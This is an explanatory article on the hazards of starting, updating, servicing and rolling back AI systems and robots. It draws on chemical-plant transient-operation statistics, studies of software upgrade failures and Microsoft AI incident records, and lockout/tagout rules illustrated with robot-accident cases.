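# Hazards of AI systems during startup, update, maintenance and rollback

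## What changes when an AI system is started, updated, serviced or rolled back

An AI system in service spends most of its time in a *steady state*, operating normally with no change in progress. A *transition* is the period in which it moves from one operating state or version to another, such as when an operator loads a model and opens it to users, replaces it with a newer one, stops it for repairs, or restores an earlier version. A transition can take seconds or weeks. During a transition, the running system may not match the test results for either the old version or the new one.

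Chemical engineers also distinguish transitions from steady operation. *Understanding and Managing the Risk during Transient Operations* (2020), a conference paper on chemical plants, defines a transient operation as the time when a process is between one operating state and another. A start-up takes equipment from a safe, idle state to safe operating conditions, and a shut-down takes it back. *Abnormal Modes of Operation* (2020), from the same congress, adds temporary operations, emergencies and maintenance, and criticises process safety for giving much of its attention to steady-state operation. The comparison with AI is limited because a plant has a recognisable idle state, with the pumps off and the pressure down. A software agent stopped halfway through a task may leave a payment half made, with no gauge to show it.

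In a hypothetical example, a bicycle parts dealer runs an assistant that reads customers' emails, issues refunds and directs a robot arm that unpacks returned goods. The dealer rents the language model from a hosting company and manages the rest of the system.

### The transitions, in order

*Startup* takes the system from idle to serving. A script loads the model's *weights* (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), starts the software that runs them, supplies instructions and tools, and connects the filters and logs the operator relies on. Skipping a step that looks like a formality can cause errors. In *Saving and Loading Models*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library PyTorch, Inkawhich (2018) warns programmers to switch a loaded model into evaluation mode. Without that one line of code, some parts of the network keep behaving as they did in training. Dropout, for example,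 keeps disabling random parts of the network. The model then gives inconsistent answers even though its weights are correct.

An *update* replaces the model, or some other part of the system, with a different version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that new models, retraining, fresh data, changes to the software around the model and connections to new tools can each invalidate earlier safety evidence. An update can also cause problems other than worse answers. The upgrade tests in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which concern agents that control a body such as a robot, include versions with a changed interface, wider permissions, worse behaviour, or a reduced ability to recover from trouble.

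An operator who cannot shut down the service for an update performs a *hot-swap*, replacing a model or component while the service keeps running. Unless the switch is instantaneous, this creates a *mixed-version period* in which old and new versions run side by side. One of the dealer's customers may send a complaint to the old version and the follow-up to the new one.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues on the vocabulary of computer failure, uses *maintenance* for every modification of a system during its use, including updates. It also classes maintenance as a development process, so maintenance can introduce faults just as the original development could. The everyday sense is narrower and covers inspecting, testing, cleaning or repairing a system that someone has taken out of normal service. This is close to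 a "turnaround" in *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety. For the dealer's robot arm, maintenance starts with lockout/tagout (isolating the machine from its energy sources, locking it off and labelling it). For the part that reads email, it might start with pausing the inbox and suspending access to the payment system.

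A *rollback* returns the system to an earlier version or saved state, ideally to a *known-good version*, meaning one that ran acceptably and that the operator can still restore. A rollback is itself a change and carries risk, because it puts an old component among newer ones. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the procedure beforehand and lists what may have to be restored along with the prompt: the configuration, the tool versions, the switches that turn features on and off, the routing of requests, and a memory format that the old version can read. A rollback does not undo some effects, such as refunds the assistant has already paid to customers.

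*Restart* and *resume* both follow a stop. A restart brings the system up again, and it differs from a first start because the stop may have left things in an unusual condition. *Process Upsets Require Focus*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), reminds plant operators that valve positions and equipment may have changed after a stop, and that an emergency shutdown can leave a plant in a different condition than a normal shutdown would. AIChE's *Introduction to Operational Readiness* therefore calls for a check before startup from any shutdown, even if nobody changed anything during it.

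Resuming means continuing unfinished work from a saved state, often without recovering everything. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, a manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, a resumed session gets back its conversation and usually its model. A command that was running during a crash does not run again, and several of the original launch settings return only if the user supplies them again.

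### The layers that can change

The phrase "the AI changed" hides at least seven different things that can change, often under the control of different people.

| Layer | What it is | At the parts dealer |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Weights | The learned numbers of the trained model | The rented language model |
| Inference software and hardware | The programs and processors that run the weights | The hosting company's servers |
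| Harness | The software around the model: system prompt, tools, memory handling, settings | The returns policy in the instructions; the refund tool |
| Safeguards | Any part that limits or watches the system | The refund filter; a clerk's approval for large sums |
| Memory and sessions | What the system keeps between and within conversations | Notes on customers; open email threads |
| Permissions and credentials | What the system may do, and the keys that prove it | The payment key and its spending limit |
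| Physical actuators | The parts that move things | The arm, its gripper and its calibration |

In *Context Scaling*, Qiu (2026) writes the model as Pθ(d | c), the probability of a decision d given a context c, where θ stands for the weights. The context is everything the model receives, including the system prompt (its standing instructions), the conversation so far, retrieved documents and tool results. Changing c may change the decision even if θ stays the same. Permissions and actuators then determine what effects the decision can have.

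The inference layer is the least intuitive, because running the same numbers on another computer doesn't always give the same result. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 101. The order depends partly on how many requests a server processes together. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) tested models that sort texts into categories, varying the processor, the number format and the grouping of requests while keeping the weights and text fixed. Differences in execution alone changed a category only when the two leading candidates were nearly tied. In some models, though, the filler that servers add to make texts equally long shifted the recorded position of every word, so the model in effect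 received a different input. Scores could also change while the category stayed the same, which matters for a filter that blocks everything above a threshold.

Not every hardware change is alarming. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studies probes, which are monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. It reports that the number of requests in a batch has little effect on the activity probes read while the model processes a prompt.

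Definitions of the harness vary. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which counts everything except the model as harness, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) also lists guardrails among the harness's parts. When managing a transition, it is better to count safeguards separately, because an operator can update the harness and forget the safeguards, or the reverse. The two can also be linked in ways that are easy to miss. In Claude Code, the software enforces the permission rules, and Anthropic notes that instructions in a prompt cannot change what those rules allow. But the software version helps determine which safeguard a user starts with. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions from a certain release onward begin by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Before that release, the default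 depended on the user's subscription plan. A routine software update can therefore replace a human reviewer with an automatic one.

Changes to an agent's memory can also affect its later behaviour. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, describes agents that save notes in a project's files and load them into the system prompt of later sessions. One of them, Cline, also reads rule files written for rival products, so a programmer who edits the rules for one agent may alter the behaviour of another.

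Suppose the weights of the dealer's assistant do not change from Monday to Friday. On Monday a 200-euro refund needs a clerk's approval because the payment key has a limit of 50 euros. On Tuesday the hosting company moves the model to processors with a coarser number format, and the assistant starts treating a type of email that had narrowly counted as a complaint as a question. On Wednesday an employee shortens the system prompt and drops a sentence about opened packaging, so the assistant starts accepting returns of half-used tubes of glue. On Thursday it saves a mistaken note that one workshop always gets free express shipping, and later conversations with that workshop start from the note. On Friday an administrator renews the payment key but forgets to set the limit, so the assistant pays the next 200-euro refund without a clerk's approval.

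The results of a safety test run on Monday would no longer have applied to the system by the weekend. Qiu makes the same point about real deployments, where stored context and adaptive policies can change behaviour after a model has passed its evaluation, and a poisoned memory can carry errors from one session to the next. Qiu therefore wants operators to keep separate records for restoring a model and for restoring the state around it.

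The dealer also cannot easily confirm that the weights stayed the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may put a new version behind an unchanged model name, although some supply an identifier that helps customers notice the change.

### Two meanings of "checkpoint"

People who train models and people who build agents both save checkpoints, and they save different things.

A *training checkpoint* is a copy of a model and its optimiser state saved during training. The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and it keeps running values that influence the next adjustment. Inkawhich's recipe saves the weights, the optimiser state, the current epoch (a full pass through the training data) and the latest loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). The checkpoint is often two or three times as large as the model alone. The weights are enough to run the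 model, but resuming training requires the rest as well. Many researchers also call the finished weights a checkpoint.

An *agent checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's conversation, progress or files from which the agent can continue. It normally contains no model weights. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing designs by their *recovery boundary*, the set of things that a rollback restores. Some designs save the state that the agent's framework tracks, such as messages and pending steps. Others save the project files, and a few copy a whole virtual machine with its running programs. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, saves framework state, and LangChain describes a snapshot at every step of the workflow. Long-term memory is kept in a separate store. LangChain warns that checkpoints held only in a computer's working memory disappear when the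 process restarts.

Claude Code records the state of files before each user prompt and lets the user restore the files, the conversation, or both. Restoring does not undo changes that the agent made through shell commands. A saved session may also date from a time when the agent had more permissions than it has now. The design in *Agent libOS* (2026) checks permissions again whenever someone starts a copy from a checkpoint, so the copy cannot regain a permission that the operator has withdrawn.

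Restoring a saved state is also different from replaying a run. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, restores a saved state, verifies it, and then lets the model choose new actions from there. A replay repeats a finished run and can differ from the original when, for example, a command depends on the network.

### Three kinds of failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A *failure* occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error. A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant.

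Some failures happen only during a transition. If two versions of a dealer's AI assistant read the same inbox for ten minutes, a customer may receive two refunds, even if each version works correctly on its own. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer networks, requires the network to stay safe throughout a change. It writes this as I(xₜ) = 1 for every moment t from 0 to T, where xₜ is the state of the network at that moment and I equals 1 when the state meets all the safety conditions. A test of the finished configuration checks only the state at the end, so it can miss failures that occur during the change.

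Other transitions go smoothly but introduce a fault that shows up later. For example, an update deletes a line about customs duty, and nobody notices until the first return from Norway three weeks later. By then the staff may have made several other changes, any of which could look like the cause.

A transition can also leave a safeguard absent or mismatched. For example, an update might rename the refund tool while the refund filter still checks for the old name. This is also a fault, of the type that Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets an external one do harm. It deserves its own heading because it can go unnoticed. The assistant may issue correct refunds for months with the filter checking nothing, until a customer sends a fraudulent claim. Reviewing those refunds will not reveal the gap, so somebody has to test the filter with a refund it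 should stop. Engineers who apply the hazard analysis in *Using the STAMP Systems-Based Approach to Identify Hazards* (2022) to start-up and maintenance look specifically for controls that are unsafe or missing in that phase, and the dealer would need to do something similar.

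## How far failures cluster around changes, and why

Chemical engineers and software engineers both hold that failures concentrate around changes, and both cite striking figures to support this. Some of the figures are old, some measure different things under the same name, and two of the best known are hard to reconcile. The evidence supports the claim fairly well for chemical plants. There is much less evidence for AI services, and one of the two most relevant studies found that most failures occurred during normal operation.

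### Chemical plants

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) states that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation, citing the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. The CSB also states, citing a "2010 study", that half of the incidents in refining happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

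Both figures are older than the publications that quote them. The figure in CCPS's 1995 guidelines comes from a 1992 catalogue of large property losses. The 2010 study is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing magazine article in which two ExxonMobil engineers explain a method for reviewing procedures. For the incident figure, they cite three 1998 papers by the consultant I. M. Duguid. Duguid's *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (2008) reports on a database of about 1,000 incidents and puts the share outside normal operation at 45%, but its list of training points for operators gives the share as "over half".

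Some process safety engineers go further and place about 75% of major accidents in non-routine operations, which take up only 1 to 5% of a plant's year. To compare the danger of an hour in each state, divide each share of accidents by the matching share of time. If a fraction s of accidents happens in a fraction t of the time, the ratio of the two rates is

R = (s / t) ÷ ((1 − s) / (1 − t))

With s = 0.75 and t = 0.05, the first bracket is 15 and the second is about 0.263, so R = 57. An hour of non-routine operation would be 57 times as dangerous as an hour of normal running. The table shows the same calculation for the other figures.

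| Figure | Share of incidents | Share of time | Rate compared with normal running |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The 75% claim, longest period | 75% | 5% | 57 times |
| The 75% claim, shortest period | 75% | 1% | 297 times |
| Chemical Processing | 50% or more | Under 10% | At least 9 times |
| Duguid's share, assuming 10% of the time | 45% | 10% | About 7 times |
| The fivefold figure, assuming 5% of the time | 21% (calculated) | 5% | 5 times |

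The last row shows that the fivefold and 75% figures conflict. If startups were five times as dangerous per hour and took 5% of the time, they would account for about a fifth of incidents, not three quarters. Different definitions explain some of the gap, since the fivefold figure covers startup alone and the 75% figure covers all non-routine work. But CSB also reports CCPS's finding that a majority of incidents happen during startup, which is "a small portion" of a plant's operating life. At a fivefold hourly rate, startups would have to fill a sixth of that life to produce even half of the incidents. "Five times more often" may compare two counts of incidents rather than hourly rates.

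A narrow definition can also make the clustering almost disappear. According to CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005), only three (8%) of the 38 major incidents that the board had investigated since 1998 occurred during startup of continuous process equipment, although those three killed 22 people. This count leaves out other serious incidents that happened while workers were starting batch processes or doing maintenance after a power cut.

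The most careful count is by two insurance engineers, Jarvis and Goddard (2017). *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* covers 100 fires and explosions from 1996 to 2015, each costing over 50 million dollars, and classifies them by operating mode using written definitions. About 36 of the losses occurred in normal running and 64 outside it. In 43 cases, pipework or equipment had failed mechanically, mostly through corrosion, and 72% of those losses occurred in normal running, compared with only 9% of the other 57.

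Seventeen of the 64 fall under "abnormal or unplanned" operation, which includes blockages, power failures and running outside safe limits. A developing accident can itself put a plant in that category, so these cases are poor evidence that transitions cause accidents. The remaining 47 occurred during maintenance or planned but infrequent work. Nineteen of them happened during start-ups, and none during planned shutdowns.

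Jarvis and Goddard give no operating hours, but their counts allow a rough check of the fivefold figure. They count 19 losses in start-up and 36 in normal running. If the hourly rate were five times higher in start-up, plants would have to spend an hour starting up for every nine or ten hours of running. That seems far too much for plants that run for years between overhauls, even allowing for start-ups of single pieces of equipment. For losses of this size, the true ratio is probably well above five.

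*The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) reports that over 90% of losses from operational failures occurred in transient or maintenance states. The percentage comes from a 2016 edition of the same analysis, so it isn't independent support. It also excludes mechanical failures, which can result from corrosion that continues whether or not anyone is changing anything, so the clustering is strong only for losses that depend on what people do with the plant.

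### Software and medical devices

Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, its practice of having software engineers run its services, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* gives similar figures, drawn from thousands of reviews that its engineers wrote after outages between 2010 and 2017. New program code triggered 37% of the outages, new configuration another 31%, and hardware 2%. Roth (2015), in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, also says that most outages of Google services result from deploying a change, but this evidence comes from the same company.

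The 70% is a share of outages, so the risk of a single change can't be calculated from it alone. Suppose a service has 100 outages in a year and changes cause 70 of them. That is one outage for every ten changes if its engineers made 700 changes, and one for every thousand if they made 70,000. The share also depends on how many outages have other causes. If the engineers halve the other 30 outages, the share due to changes rises to 82%, even though changes are no riskier than before.

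The exposure formula also cannot turn this share into a rate. It needs a period without changes for comparison, and a large internet company may not have one because it may deploy software thousands of times a day. The plant figures also count accidents that happened during a period, whatever their cause, while Google counts outages that a change set off. If an update introduced a fault and unusual traffic exposed it three weeks later, Google's statistics might list the outage under user behaviour.

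Sources also differ in what they count as a change. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Google includes a new type of user traffic among the changes that cause most outages. *Incidents*, an analysis of outages at a large enterprise, counts software releases, manual changes, configuration and experiments on users as changes, and still attributes only about a third of the outages' impact to them.

The share of failures attributed to changes is much smaller under a stricter definition. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) counts only failures that cannot occur outside an upgrade. It excludes ordinary bugs in the new version, which would also appear on a fresh installation. By that definition, only 7 of 198 randomly chosen failures (3.5%) in an earlier study were upgrade failures. The paper also cites a study of 597 cloud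 outages, 16% of which involved a hardware or software upgrade. Both figures can be consistent with Google's 70%, because most failures that follow a release may come from faults in the new version and only a few from the switch itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998, and its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of the 242 (79%, or about 6% of all the recalls), the defect came from a change that the manufacturer made after first producing and distributing the software. This share also doesn't show whether a change is more likely to cause a failure than a first release, because a product has one first release and may have dozens of later changes. MD+DI's *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic* reports that recalls over the control of software changes grew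 by 214% between 2010 and 2015, compared with 96% for recalls over software design, but growth rates don't show which of the two was more common.

### AI services

Two studies of AI services, both by researchers working with Microsoft's incident records, come closest to showing how far failures cluster around changes, and why. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the severe incidents, the main symptom was degraded performance in 49.8%, deployment failure in 35.7% and invalid output in 14.5%.

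The middle figure counts deployment failures, a symptom meaning that something did not start or become available. The category combines failures to deploy a model (12.0%), failures to deploy computing, network or storage resources (14.4%) and failed calls to the interface through which customers adapt models to their own data (9.3%). Faulty infrastructure can cause such failures without any update, so the figure does not show that a third of incidents came from updates. Among the causes, the researchers labelled only 6.4% as configuration updates.

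Engineers resolved 15.2% of the severe incidents with a rollback, which normally makes sense only when a change triggered the problem. Changes therefore probably triggered at least 15% of these incidents. The true share is likely higher, since engineers also dealt with bad changes in other ways.

People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitors for the AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so these differences may reflect immaturity more than anything peculiar to AI. But if the same pattern holds for bad updates, an operator who waits for an alarm will first learn of many of them from customers.

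*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) provides the main evidence against this clustering. It classifies all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs AI models. In 94 of them (about 60%), the inference engine failed. This is the software that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. More than two thirds of those failures were timeouts or exhausted resources, which a busy service can produce without anyone changing anything. Only six incidents were classified as operational failures, and only about two of those were rollout failures.

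Two out of 156 is surely too low a count of the incidents linked to changes. Around eight others involved misconfigured deployment templates, and about 20 involved wrong or missing headers, the labels that accompany a request. Ranganathan and colleagues report that checking headers in advance reduced errors during deployments, so at least some of the 20 must have happened during deployments. Adding both groups to the original two gives about 30 incidents, or 19%. The true share could be higher still, because the classification doesn't show how many engine failures began with a new engine version.

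The two studies together suggest that changes cause a substantial minority of severe incidents in AI services, but they do not support a figure like Google's 70%. Both also rely on incident records at one company, so an update that made a model easier to misuse would be counted only if somebody noticed and reported it.

### Parts that disagree about state or version

Engineers understand fairly well how changes cause failures, even where the overall share of failures due to changes is uncertain. The best-documented mechanism is that two versions handle data incompatibly. For example, the new version may need something in a file that the old version never wrote. One upgrade of Mesos, a program that distributes work across many computers, crashed every worker machine because the new version looked for an identifier that was missing from the state the old version had saved.

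Zhang and colleagues studied 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems, mostly databases and tools for managing groups of computers. In 63% of the failures, the old and new versions were built on incompatible assumptions about data. About 60% of these cases involved stored data, which can cause failures even if the operator shuts everything down before switching versions. The rest involved messages between machines and happened only while machines were running different versions.

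A small edit can be enough to cause a failure. HDFS, a file system spread over many machines, identified types of storage by their position in a list. A developer added a new type in the middle, which moved every later type down by one, so the same number could refer to different types on machines running the old and new versions.

In another third of the cases, the upgrade procedure conflicted with normal work. For example, one HDFS client program waited 30 seconds for a storage machine to restart, which was long enough for an ordinary restart but too short for an upgrade. The client then marked the healthy machine as bad, which could leave newly written data with too few copies.

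Upgrade failures are rare, but they tend to be severe. Two thirds of the 123 upgrade failures studied affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in general. Of the 112 with usable version information, 63% were discovered only after release. The sample isn't random, because it came from searching bug reports for the word "upgrade", and users who went back to the old version may never have filed a report. Going back to the old version doesn't always help. After one HDFS upgrade, the new version saved its record of the file system without an index it needed, and all the files became inaccessible.

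Such faults persist in mature software. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically generates upgrade tests. The tool found 15 previously unknown data-format faults in the latest stable versions of three storage systems. Six could crash the whole group of machines, and four could lose or corrupt data. The paper traces two large outages to the same type of fault: CrowdStrike's in 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers, and Google Cloud's in June 2025.

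AI services have the same problem. Chen and colleagues describe errors caused by a mismatch between the code for adapting models and the code for running them. Engineers fixed these errors by restoring an earlier inference engine in the affected regions. In the upgrade study, 70% of failures had obvious symptoms such as crashes. Mismatches may be harder to notice in language models, because a model that finds an old note in an unfamiliar format in its memory may act on a plausible misreading instead of crashing.

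People's assumptions about equipment can conflict with its actual state in the same way. At a Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, in 2013, someone opened the hot water to a clean standby heat exchanger while a supervisor was dealing with the fouled one. Clarke explains that the standby should have been isolated under nitrogen, but it had filled with propane at some point in the previous 16 months. The valves that would have let the propane escape were closed. The vessel exploded about three minutes after the hot water was opened, killing two people.

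### Missing safeguards, unpractised procedures, haste and load

Some work is impossible with every safeguard in place. A technician who repairs a robot inside its safety fence, for instance, no longer has the fence for protection. People therefore build ways around safeguards, and a bypass meant for one situation can then be used in others. At Formosa Plastics in Illinois, an interlock kept a reactor's bottom valve closed while the reactor was under pressure, and workers could override it in an emergency with a set of air hoses. In a 2004 accident that killed five people, a worker who was cleaning one reactor apparently went to another in the same position in a neighbouring group. That reactor was under pressure, so the worker must have used the bypass to open its valve.

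A safeguard may also not be working yet. At Bayer CropScience in West Virginia in 2008, staff restarted a unit after replacing its control system. According to the CSB, they had not tested or calibrated the equipment, and the operators lacked adequate training on the new controls. A runaway reaction killed two people. In software, the check that should reject a bad version can fail. Chen and colleagues describe deployments in which the code ignored an error, so an invalid model kept serving requests.

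Lack of practice makes all of this worse. CCPS notes that continuous plants may start up so rarely that staff have little experience of the steps, many of which they must do by hand from inexact instructions. More reliable equipment reduces practice further, because operators see fewer stops. Software teams often have the opposite problem, releasing so frequently that the work becomes routine. Google names fatigue and inattention to repetitive tasks as reasons to automate releases. Such teams are more likely to lack practice at a full restart or a return to a much older version than at routine releases.

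Transitions also tend to be rushed. A stopped plant earns nothing, and the people restarting it may have worked long hours during the shutdown. In software, the urgent change is often a repair. On 29 February 2012, a leap-day bug took down Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Developers deployed an upgrade to fix it, but the upgrade was incompatible with a network component and caused another outage, which lasted three hours. Zhang and colleagues note that when an upgrade is urgent, teams often have no time to test it carefully on a small share of traffic, even though they are most likely to make a mistake then.

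Load causes trouble during a change because the service usually has less capacity while demand stays the same. In one type of incident in the Microsoft records, engineers set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed during maintenance, and performance collapsed. The change can also create extra work. In one upgrade of the database Cassandra, each upgraded machine caused all the others to reorganise their table descriptions, which created millions of tasks and overloaded the network. Users' programs may add to the load by repeating failed requests, sometimes until the overload sustains itself. Some of the timeouts that look like steady-state failures may therefore have started with a loss of capacity during a change.

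### Test evidence that belongs to the old version

Testers might find any of these problems, but they usually examine a system in one version and one state. Clarke finds this gap in the hazard reviews at both Formosa and Geismar. Neither of the two reviews at Formosa covered reactor cleaning. At Geismar, the company added valves that made it possible to isolate one heat exchanger, and it reviewed the hazards only afterward.

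Testing the old and new versions of software separately does not check whether the new version can read the old one's data. Standard test frameworks for the systems Zhang and colleagues studied run against one version at a time.

Their results suggest that many upgrade failures are missed because nobody looks for them, even though they are not hard to reproduce. None of the 123 failures needed more than three machines, and close to 90% needed no special timing. Testing each version only against the next would expose more than 80%. The remaining obstacle is the time that testing takes. Han and colleagues point out that a storage system can perform hundreds of thousands of ordinary operations in a second, while a single upgrade can take tens of seconds or minutes. A tester with limited time can therefore try far fewer upgrades than ordinary operations, and has to pick the ones most likely to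 fail.

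## Taking a robot or an agent out of service for maintenance

Technicians working inside a robot's safety fence rely on lockout/tagout, and each keeps the key to their own lock. In the United States, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1989, requires this procedure for servicing during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. The rule doesn't cover normal production unless someone has to bypass a guard or reach into the danger zone. Even then, it exempts small, routine adjustments if the worker has other effective protection.

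### Locking out a robot cell

The rule sets the order of the steps. Suppose the parts dealer's robot arm needs a new gripper. The arm runs on mains electricity and the gripper runs on compressed air. A conveyor with its own power supply brings in the parcels.

1. The technician identifies every energy source and its size before anyone switches anything off. Here these are the two electrical supplies, the compressed air and the weight of the raised arm.
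2. After telling the staff who work nearby, the technician shuts the cell down in the normal way. An abrupt stop could leave the arm holding a heavy parcel in mid-air.
3. The technician isolates the cell by opening the disconnect switches for the arm and the conveyor and closing the air valve.
4. A lock goes on each switch and valve to hold it in the off position, with a tag that names the person who put it there.
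5. The technician releases stored energy by bleeding the air hose, letting the electronics discharge and lowering or propping the arm. If energy could build up again, the checks continue throughout the job.
6. Before touching anything, the technician verifies the isolation. The usual way is to make sure nobody is near, press the start button, see that nothing moves, and return the control to off.
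7. The technician changes the gripper.
8. Someone clears the cell of tools, checks that its parts are intact and makes sure that everyone is out.
9. The technician removes the locks, tells the staff that they are off, and only then restores service, after whatever pre-startup review the site requires.

If several people work in the cell, each adds a personal lock and removes it on leaving, so the machine cannot start until the last person is out. Normally only the person who fitted a lock may remove it. If that person has gone home, the employer may have the lock removed, but must first confirm that the worker has left and try to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows the lock is gone before they start work again. Otherwise they might come back the next morning and reach into a machine that is no longer locked.

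The rule permits a tag without a lock in limited cases, such as when a switch has nowhere to attach a lock. It also requires employers to teach workers that tags are only warnings and "may evoke a false sense of security".

### Why a stop button does not isolate a machine

OSHA defines an energy isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy. The definition excludes push buttons, selector switches and other parts of the control circuit. A disconnect switch breaks the current's path, whereas a stop button usually sends a signal to a controller or relay, and the supply stays live up to that point. The machine stays still only as long as the control system works and nobody resets it. A command typed into a computer has the same weakness and passes through more software.

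Many robots also stop to wait for a signal, and a repair can supply it. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual for inspectors, describes a service worker who cleaned a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck the worker. A driverless forklift killed a man in a similar way at a water-bottling company in 2015. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues report in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* that the forklift had stopped for an obstruction and sounded an alarm. Investigators believe the man pulled a piece of plastic off the forks without first pressing the emergency stop. With the obstruction gone, the forklift resumed automatically and its raised forks came down on him.

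Interlocked gates can create the same false confidence. OSHA's *Automotive Component Lubrication Robotics* describes an employer whose gates turned the robots off when opened but did not cut their energy. A worker who went in to free a jammed arm tripped an electric eye, and the robot cycled, striking the worker's arm and injecting it with grease. The employer argued that lockout was unnecessary because the arm could not move once the gate was open.

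Even well-designed stop functions can fail while meeting their reliability targets. According to a table from IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, the 2025 international robot standard requires a protective stop, triggered by a gate or light curtain, to reach performance level d by default, while an emergency stop needs only level c. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level c allows fewer than three. A dangerous failure is one that could leave the function unavailable when someone needs it. A thousand robots running all year accumulate 8.76 million hours, so at those limits they could have up to about nine dangerous failures a year at level d and 26 at level c. Most would hurt nobody because nobody would be within reach at the time, but maintenance workers are within reach for hours.

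### Working on a robot that has power

Some jobs can't be done with the power off. If a technician only needs to see the machine move, OSHA allows a temporary return of power. The technician must clear the tools, get everyone out, remove the locks, run the test, and lock the machine out again before continuing, in that order.

Someone teaching a robot or looking for a fault may have to stand close enough to see where the gripper goes. For such work OSHA's manual calls for manual mode, in which that person controls the robot from a portable panel called a teach pendant and the robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. If the person takes half a second to react, the robot travels at most 12.5 centimetres in that time, compared with a metre at two metres per second.

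The pendant normally has an enabling device, a switch that the person must hold in its middle position for the robot to move. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, since a frightened person may do either. Both protections apply only to the robot that pendant controls, and according to the manual, some of the cell's other safeguards may be inactive in manual mode.

Michigan State University's *Case 404* shows how narrow this protection can be. On a weld line, a robot in Cell 1 placed parts in Cell 2, where four other robots welded them, and a robot in Cell 3 took them out. When the Cell 3 robot developed a problem, a 57-year-old maintenance technician went in through Cell 3's gate, picked up that robot's pendant and apparently stepped over a lowered door into Cell 2. She had not opened the gates of Cells 1 and 2, so their interlocks stayed closed, and nobody had locked out the robots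 on either side. The door programming was supposed to keep the Cell 1 and Cell 3 robots from being in Cell 2 at the same time, but the Cell 1 robot came in with a part and crushed her head against the fixture while she held the Cell 3 robot's pendant.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, spells out more of these protections. According to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the new first part adds requirements for operating modes and for cybersecurity where it affects safety. It also divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and incorporates rules for robots that work alongside people. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition required a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. The second part, which covers complete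 installations, makes reduced speed mandatory and requires the enabling function under certain conditions. OSHA's manual still refers to the 2012 American edition, so an inspector and a new robot's manufacturer may be using different versions of the standard.

The EU Machinery Regulation is binding law and is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the requirement for lockable isolating switches and adds duties for software. Manufacturers must protect safety software against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must also log interventions and any safety software versions uploaded after sale, and keep these records for five years after each upload. If a safety function depends on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, an outside body must assess it before sale. The log could help an investigator establish which version a robot was running when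 someone entered the cell, but it does not prevent the robot from moving.

### What the death records contain

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in a national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 (78%), the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Thirty-four of the robots were fixed in place, and most seem to have been traditional industrial machines, so the deaths are weak evidence about robots controlled by learned models.

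Maintenance appears in the records of 24 of the 41 cases (59%). Seventeen of these records describe the task, and in 12 of those it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs are short, so walking to a switch and fitting a lock may take longer than the repair.

The true number of deaths is probably higher. The census has no injury code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided". Searching for brand names would not have helped, because the census removes them. The search could have missed records that called the machine a "manipulator" or mentioned only a press or a conveyor.

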